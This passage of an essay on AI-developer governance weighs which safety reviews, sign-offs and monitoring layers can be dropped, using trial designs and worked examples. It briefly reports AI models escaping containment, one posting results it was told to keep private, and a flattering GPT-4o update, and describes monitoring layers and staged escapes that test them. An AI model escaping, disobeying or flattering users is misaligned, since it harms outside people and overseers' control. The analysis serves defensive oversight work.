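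At 20 large runs a year, the developer would need seven and a half years to collect the 150 clean reviews at which the cost equals the bound. By then the early models would have little in common with the latest ones. A company whose models change this quickly may never have a long enough record for the calculation to justify dropping the review.

### Trying the removal

A trial is safer if it begins where a mistake would do least damage. The developer could stop reviewing code for its smallest training runs and keep the review for the rest. Airlines won permission in similar steps to fly twin-engine aircraft farther from an airport. The developer should leave the automated tests unchanged during the trial. If it also reduced the tests, a fault could get through and nobody could tell which change was responsible.

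While it tries going without the review, the company can keep learning about the faults the review would have caught. For example, reviewers could examine a random fifth of the unreviewed code after the training run has started. The training team would no longer have to wait for them, and the company could still estimate how many faults were getting through. During the trial, these checks would take up some of the staff time saved by dropping the review.

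A trial without accidents, like a clean record, can't rule out a rare problem. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* (2013) describes a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and moves low-risk patients to ordinary wards. After six months and 100 patients, none has had a cardiac arrest or other bad outcome. By the 3/*n* rule, the risk of an unmonitored cardiac arrest could still be as high as 3%, which would be terrible. A trial of this size can detect common problems, but to detect rare ones, staff have to watch for smaller warning signs, such as minor data faults or faults noticed by luck.

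Before the trial starts, the company should write down what would end it. At the invented developer, the list might include:

- a serious fault in any training run
- two minor faults in the same month
- new data-preparation software
- the departure of the engineer who maintains the automated tests

The first two signs are failures. The others are changes that could make the earlier evidence out of date, like the vacancy for a works engineer at Flixborough. A named person should watch for each sign and be able to restore the review at once, without first proving that dropping it caused the problem.

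The company also has to remain able to restore the review. If the reviewers move to other projects and forget the code, reinstating the rule will do little for months. Restoring the review also can't undo some decisions made without it, such as publishing a model's weights.

A fixed end date guards against a temporary exemption becoming permanent through neglect. The suspended review should resume on that date unless someone with authority decides otherwise. Hale, Borys and Adams discuss the reverse arrangement for regulations, a "sunset" provision under which a rule expires unless the agency renews it. This helps clear out trivial rules, since managers otherwise find it much easier to add a requirement than to remove one. But it is dangerous for safeguards against rare disasters, which could lapse through an oversight. Those rules should be reassessed on the set date and stay in force until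 the assessment is complete.

### Who should decide?

The people who follow a rule should help to assess it. Hale and Borys want them to help write rules and, even more importantly, keep them up to date through regular discussions with supervisors and specialists. The training team knows how long the review takes, which questions are obsolete and which faults the reviewers could never spot. An outsider who ignored this knowledge could easily remove useful parts of the review and keep useless ones.

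The training team shouldn't decide whether to drop a review, because it saves 20 hours each time it skips one and other people may bear part of any resulting loss. Frances Kelsey had no such interest when she reviewed thalidomide for the FDA. Independence isn't enough if the decision-maker relies entirely on the applicant's facts, as the NRC learned at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Whoever decides should be able to read the logs, question the reviewers and plant a few faults to see whether the review catches them.

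The reviewers aren't neutral either. Some may want to protect their jobs, and all of them are more likely to be blamed for a fault that got through than for 20 wasted hours. A better choice is a senior person whose targets don't depend on the training schedule and who is accountable for both the time the checks take and the failures they miss. A small company with nobody like this could ask a director or an outside engineer.

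Hale, Borys and Adams recommend that governments make a specific body responsible for learning which regulations work, and a company could give one person the same job for its internal rules. When the company drops a review, that person should record the evidence, any objections, the reasons for the decision and the signs that would justify restoring the review. A later manager who proposes bringing it back can then see why the company dropped it and check whether those reasons still apply.

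## Which AI sign-offs and documents could go, and which should stay?

AI developers publish few of the records needed to test their requirements properly, such as how many faults each review has caught or how often a signatory has refused to sign. The verdicts in the table are therefore judgements, based on what each requirement is for, what else does the same job, and whether a developer could undo the damage if dropping it was a mistake.

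| Requirement | Function | What else does the job | If dropping it is a mistake | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the same facts under several frameworks | Informs different readers | One shared record | Easy to undo | Merge | Moderate: the overlap is plain, its cost isn't |
| Full re-testing by the calendar when a model hasn't changed | Finds abilities that earlier tests missed | Short automated tests at trigger points | Easy to undo unless the weights are public | Replace | Limited |
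| Second approval of each minor update | Catches what the first approver missed | Automated tests and sampling | Easy to undo if the old version is available | Replace after a trial | Limited |
| Signatures from people who can't judge or refuse | Adds a check in theory | Usually another signatory | Easy to undo | Remove or repair | Moderate: accident inquiries and interviews |
| Review before a model gains wider access | Keeps a dangerous model from new people and systems | Isolation and monitoring, in part | Often permanent | Keep | Moderate: incidents |
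| Monitoring coverage | Finds misbehaviour that other safeguards let through | Very little | Often permanent | Keep | Moderate: incidents and one replay |
| Written acceptance of residual risk | Records who accepted the risk, why, and what would reopen the decision | Nothing | Hard to reconstruct later | Keep | Weak, but the cost is tiny |
| Incident records | Show which safeguards failed | Nothing | Lost evidence is gone | Keep | Moderate: accident inquiries |
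| Authority to stop outside the product line | Ends work that others gain from continuing | The board, slowly | Often permanent | Keep | Moderate: case histories |
| Outside assessment | Checks the company's own claims | Public auditors, from 2028 | Slow to undo | Keep and widen | Moderate: a randomised study in another field |
| Human authorship and human review | Makes people examine the risk | AI systems, perhaps | Depends on the decision | Unsettled | Growing, mostly from software and science |

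### Duplicate reports and calendar tests

OpenAI has described how it handles severe risks in its Preparedness Framework, its Frontier Governance Framework and an update for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). It also reported on its testing to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The two frameworks overlap, as OpenAI acknowledges. Their biological thresholds are nearly the same, with High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework corresponding to Tier 2 and Tier 3 in the governance framework. The governance framework also covers manipulation and loss of control, and it applies legal definitions that the older framework doesn't use.

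*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that uncoordinated efforts to improve the field could duplicate work and leave people unsure what applies where. A developer could keep one record of each test result, model version and safeguard, and draw every report from it. Staff would then correct a mistake once instead of in each report.

The drawback of merging is that an unnoticed mistake would reach every reader, so someone who didn't compile the record should check a sample of it against the raw results. Merging would be the wrong choice if a different author now worked from the raw results for each report, because differences between the reports would expose errors. The company must still give each reader what they need, such as the sample outputs that the EU's AI Office receives.

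Full re-testing on a fixed schedule is harder to judge, because a developer can't be certain that a model's abilities are unchanged without testing them. The governance framework allows for lighter tests at "trigger points", such as the release of an updated model or a reason to think that its risks have changed. Testing at these points makes more sense than testing on fixed dates if the triggers include changes around the model, because better supporting software or a newly discovered jailbreak can make an unchanged model more dangerous.

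No single measure is enough to trigger full re-testing. For example, the perplexity measure that OpenAI has proposed misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A short automated test on a fixed date would guard against unnoticed changes. To check whether scheduled full re-tests can be dropped safely, a developer could fully re-test a few models that it believes haven't changed. If those tests kept finding abilities that the short ones missed, the developer should keep the scheduled full re-tests.

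### When does a signature add nothing?

A signature adds no check if the signer can't judge the matter or can't refuse. The clearest example is the work permit with four signatures that the Colorado researchers described. A developer can look for other such signatures by sending each signatory a file with an important test result missing, to see whether they notice. It should also ask what would happen if that person refused to sign.

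Some signers will notice the gap but have no power to act on it. The company should give them that power or stop calling their contribution an approval. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, can only advise. Its advice is worth keeping because its members have read the evidence. Also asking them to sign the release would wrongly suggest that they could have prevented it.

Removing a sign-off can leave nobody outside the team aware of a decision if the signer was the only outsider who heard about it. Sending that person a notice instead would keep them informed without delaying the work. If recipients often raise objections that change decisions, the company should give them back a formal role.

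### What should stay

Review before wider access has the strongest case for staying, because a release review would have come too late for the worst incidents so far. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two that OpenAI disclosed within days of each other in July 2026. One was the break-in at Hugging Face. In the other, an unreleased model that had been told to keep its benchmark results private got onto the internet and posted them publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the danger to a new aircraft on a test flight falling on people who weren't passengers.

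A developer could still shorten the review for a small step, such as giving 20 more researchers the same tools under the same safeguards. The case for lighter reviews would be stronger if outside teams repeatedly tried to break the containment and failed.

Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, so developers will be tempted to cut back on it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three layers of monitoring. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript. These layers may not fail independently. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when every stage uses the same context and the same family of models, several apparent layers may be "several views of one failure path".

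OpenAI could find out which layers it needs by staging escapes with one layer switched off at a time. A layer that never caught anything the others missed, across many different attacks, might be worth dropping. Leaving whole categories of a capable model's work unmonitored would be riskier, since the Hugging Face breach began in evaluations that the monitors didn't cover.

Written acceptance of residual risk takes a few hours. Suppose an executive accepts a risk because the model has no internet access. If the document lists internet access as a condition that ends the acceptance, a configuration error that gives the model access should reopen the decision at once, without an argument about whether the error matters. But somebody has to watch for that condition. If it occurred and nobody reopened the decision, the document would be clutter until the company connected it to an alert.

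A company needs incident records to judge every other requirement. OpenAI's investigators could hardly have discovered the failed escape attempt of 8 May 2026 without a record of what the agents had done. A company can merge its incident forms, but it should keep the underlying logs, including those of near misses.

The authority to stop work has to sit outside the product line because a failure to stop may do permanent harm, while a mistaken stop usually just wastes computing time and delays a launch. OpenAI's Control Room can halt a job within seconds, but somebody still has to decide to use it. If false stops are frequent, the developer should improve the alerts rather than give the decision to people with a launch date to meet.

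Outside assessment should stay, but the present arrangements at OpenAI are too narrow to replace any internal check. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that employees "help you find your blind spots", and a worried employee may not want the company to know about the conversation. Some assessments could go once public auditors with better access do the same work.

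### Can AI systems write the documents or do the reviews?

Developers have a strong incentive to try, because people can't read everything that AI systems now produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed, and the company met it in April 2026. By then the total number of changes had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes.

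The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. Since the total number of changes had also tripled, about nine times as many as before went through without human review.

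Despite this, engineers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes. That is mildly reassuring, but someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change. He and colleagues say that their measures miss incidents and slow damage to the code, so they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The study also covers only one company, which makes customer-support software, where most mistakes do far less harm than a model escaping its isolation.

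Other studies found similar patterns. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, where anyone can read the code, nobody else reviewed or commented on 79% of the accepted changes people had made with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI, where people reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes and typically eight percentage points fewer of the AI-written ones. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for much of it.

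AI reviewers may not solve the problem of volume either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and didn't find support for the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulty. That may be because teams with too much to review are the ones that adopt it.

AI reviewers vary widely in accuracy. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This weakness is serious for safety documents, where the worst fault is often a missing test or an unlisted hazard. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by objecting to nearly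 everything.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.4 could judge 908 criticisms of scientific papers. The model rejected 41 that both human experts thought correct and accepted 13 that both thought wrong. If a developer used a model to sort its testers' concerns before a launch, the wrongly rejected ones would matter most, because people might never look at them again.

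People can't safely consider only the findings that a model marks as serious. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models reviewing a different model's work gave one of the two highest severity labels to 70% of their correct findings and 55% of their false alarms, although some of those false alarms may have been real defects that the researchers hadn't planted.

The harder problem is that a reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the model it reviews. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from one family are so alike in design and training that the second adds little unless it can check the code against something external. Models from different companies can also make similar errors. On 568 forecasting questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human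 forecasters. Those models are old now, and forecasting differs from finding faults. Litvak's systems overlapped less, which is why pooling them helped so much.

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) reports the most useful experiment for anyone designing a second approval. An AI verifier examined each proposed action twice, and the action went ahead only if it passed both checks. The researchers varied the model and the source of information, and counted how many unsafe proposals got through.

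| Second check | Unsafe proposals approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% |

Giving the second reviewer different information helped far more than using a different reviewer. The benchmark was about faulty data, which favours this result, and the advantage shrank when every source was bad. A second manager's sign-off probably also adds less when both managers have read the same summary.

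For now, AI reviewers are worth using as an extra check, with a person still responsible for the sign-off. AI systems can also draft the parts of a document that staff can verify against logs, such as test scores and dates. People should write the argument that the risk is acceptable, because much of the benefit comes from working it out. None of these studies tested AI-written safety cases, so that advice could be too cautious.

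A developer could settle the question for its own reviews by measuring how often the AI reviewer and people miss the same faults, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes for hospitals. If the AI reviewer found at least as many faults as people did, including omissions, and missed different ones, it could take over some reviews. The developer would have to repeat the test whenever either model changed.

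### Replacing a second approval, from start to finish

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and to monitor what people no longer read.

Suppose a developer makes 400 minor updates a year to models that run on its own servers. The head of the team that wrote each update approves it, and so does a second approver from another department, who spends three hours on it. The product team wants to drop the second approval.

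Staff trace the rule to an update that accidentally switched off a safety filter in one language. The rule should therefore prevent updates from weakening a safeguard or changing the model's behaviour without anyone noticing. This could easily happen again, so the company needs another way to catch such updates.

It also needs a definition of "minor" that doesn't depend on how important an update feels. The company excludes any update that changes the training rewards, the model's tools and permissions, its safeguards, or who can use it. Staff then test the definition on past incidents. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users correctly falls outside the definition, because OpenAI had changed the rewards by starting to train the model on users' ratings.

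Next, the company plants 40 faults in practice updates. Automated tests catch 34. The second approver catches 12, only one of which the tests missed. The approver caught that one by noticing a folder in a test log that was missing from the team's summary. The company writes an automatic check that compares each summary with a list of what actually changed. With only 40 faults, the share that only the approver would catch could still be as high as 11%, so the company doesn't rely on this result alone.

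Under the new arrangement, an update still needs both approvals if any of these triggers applies:

- it falls outside the definition of minor
- its summary doesn't match the list of changes
- a safety score moves further than it does between repeated tests of the same model
- a safety score has drifted too far since the last version that had both approvals

The last trigger is there because each of 50 updates could look harmless compared with the one before, as each new level of seal damage did at NASA.

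A computer then randomly picks one in five of the remaining updates for a full review before release. It picks after the team has submitted the update, so that the team takes care over every one. The reviewer spends six hours instead of three, and works from the raw test results and the changes rather than the summary.

The trial lasts six months. Of 200 updates, the triggers send 30 to the second approver and the draw picks 34 of the other 170 for full review. The remaining 136 go out with one approval. Reviewing takes 294 hours instead of 600.

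The 34 full reviews find no serious fault. By the 3/*n* rule, up to about 9% of the updates could still contain one, or 12 of the 136 that nobody else examined. The company can accept that uncertainty only because its definition of these updates excludes the most dangerous changes and it can restore an earlier version within minutes. The same result would not justify dropping the review of a new model.

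Before the trial, the company wrote down what would bring back the second approval for every update:

- a serious fault in any update that went out with one approval
- two updates in a month that staff had wrongly classed as minor
- a repeat of the planted-fault test in which automated tests catch fewer than 80%
- a drill in which restoring the old version takes more than an hour
- new test software or a new underlying model

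A named engineer in the safety department watches for these signs and can restore the rule the same day without asking anyone. The company also corrected its public description of the approvals before the trial began.

The head of safety assurance, who has no launch targets, makes the final decision. The product team supplies figures and the second approvers can file written objections, but neither group has a vote. If the head of safety assurance has not decided by the end of the six months, both approvals are required again.

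One of the 34 reviews did find an update that staff had wrongly classed as minor, even though it reworded the model's refusals. The head of safety assurance adds refusals to the list of exclusions and extends the arrangement for a year. The product team also asks to use it for models whose weights the company publishes, but the head of safety assurance says no because the company couldn't recall a faulty version.
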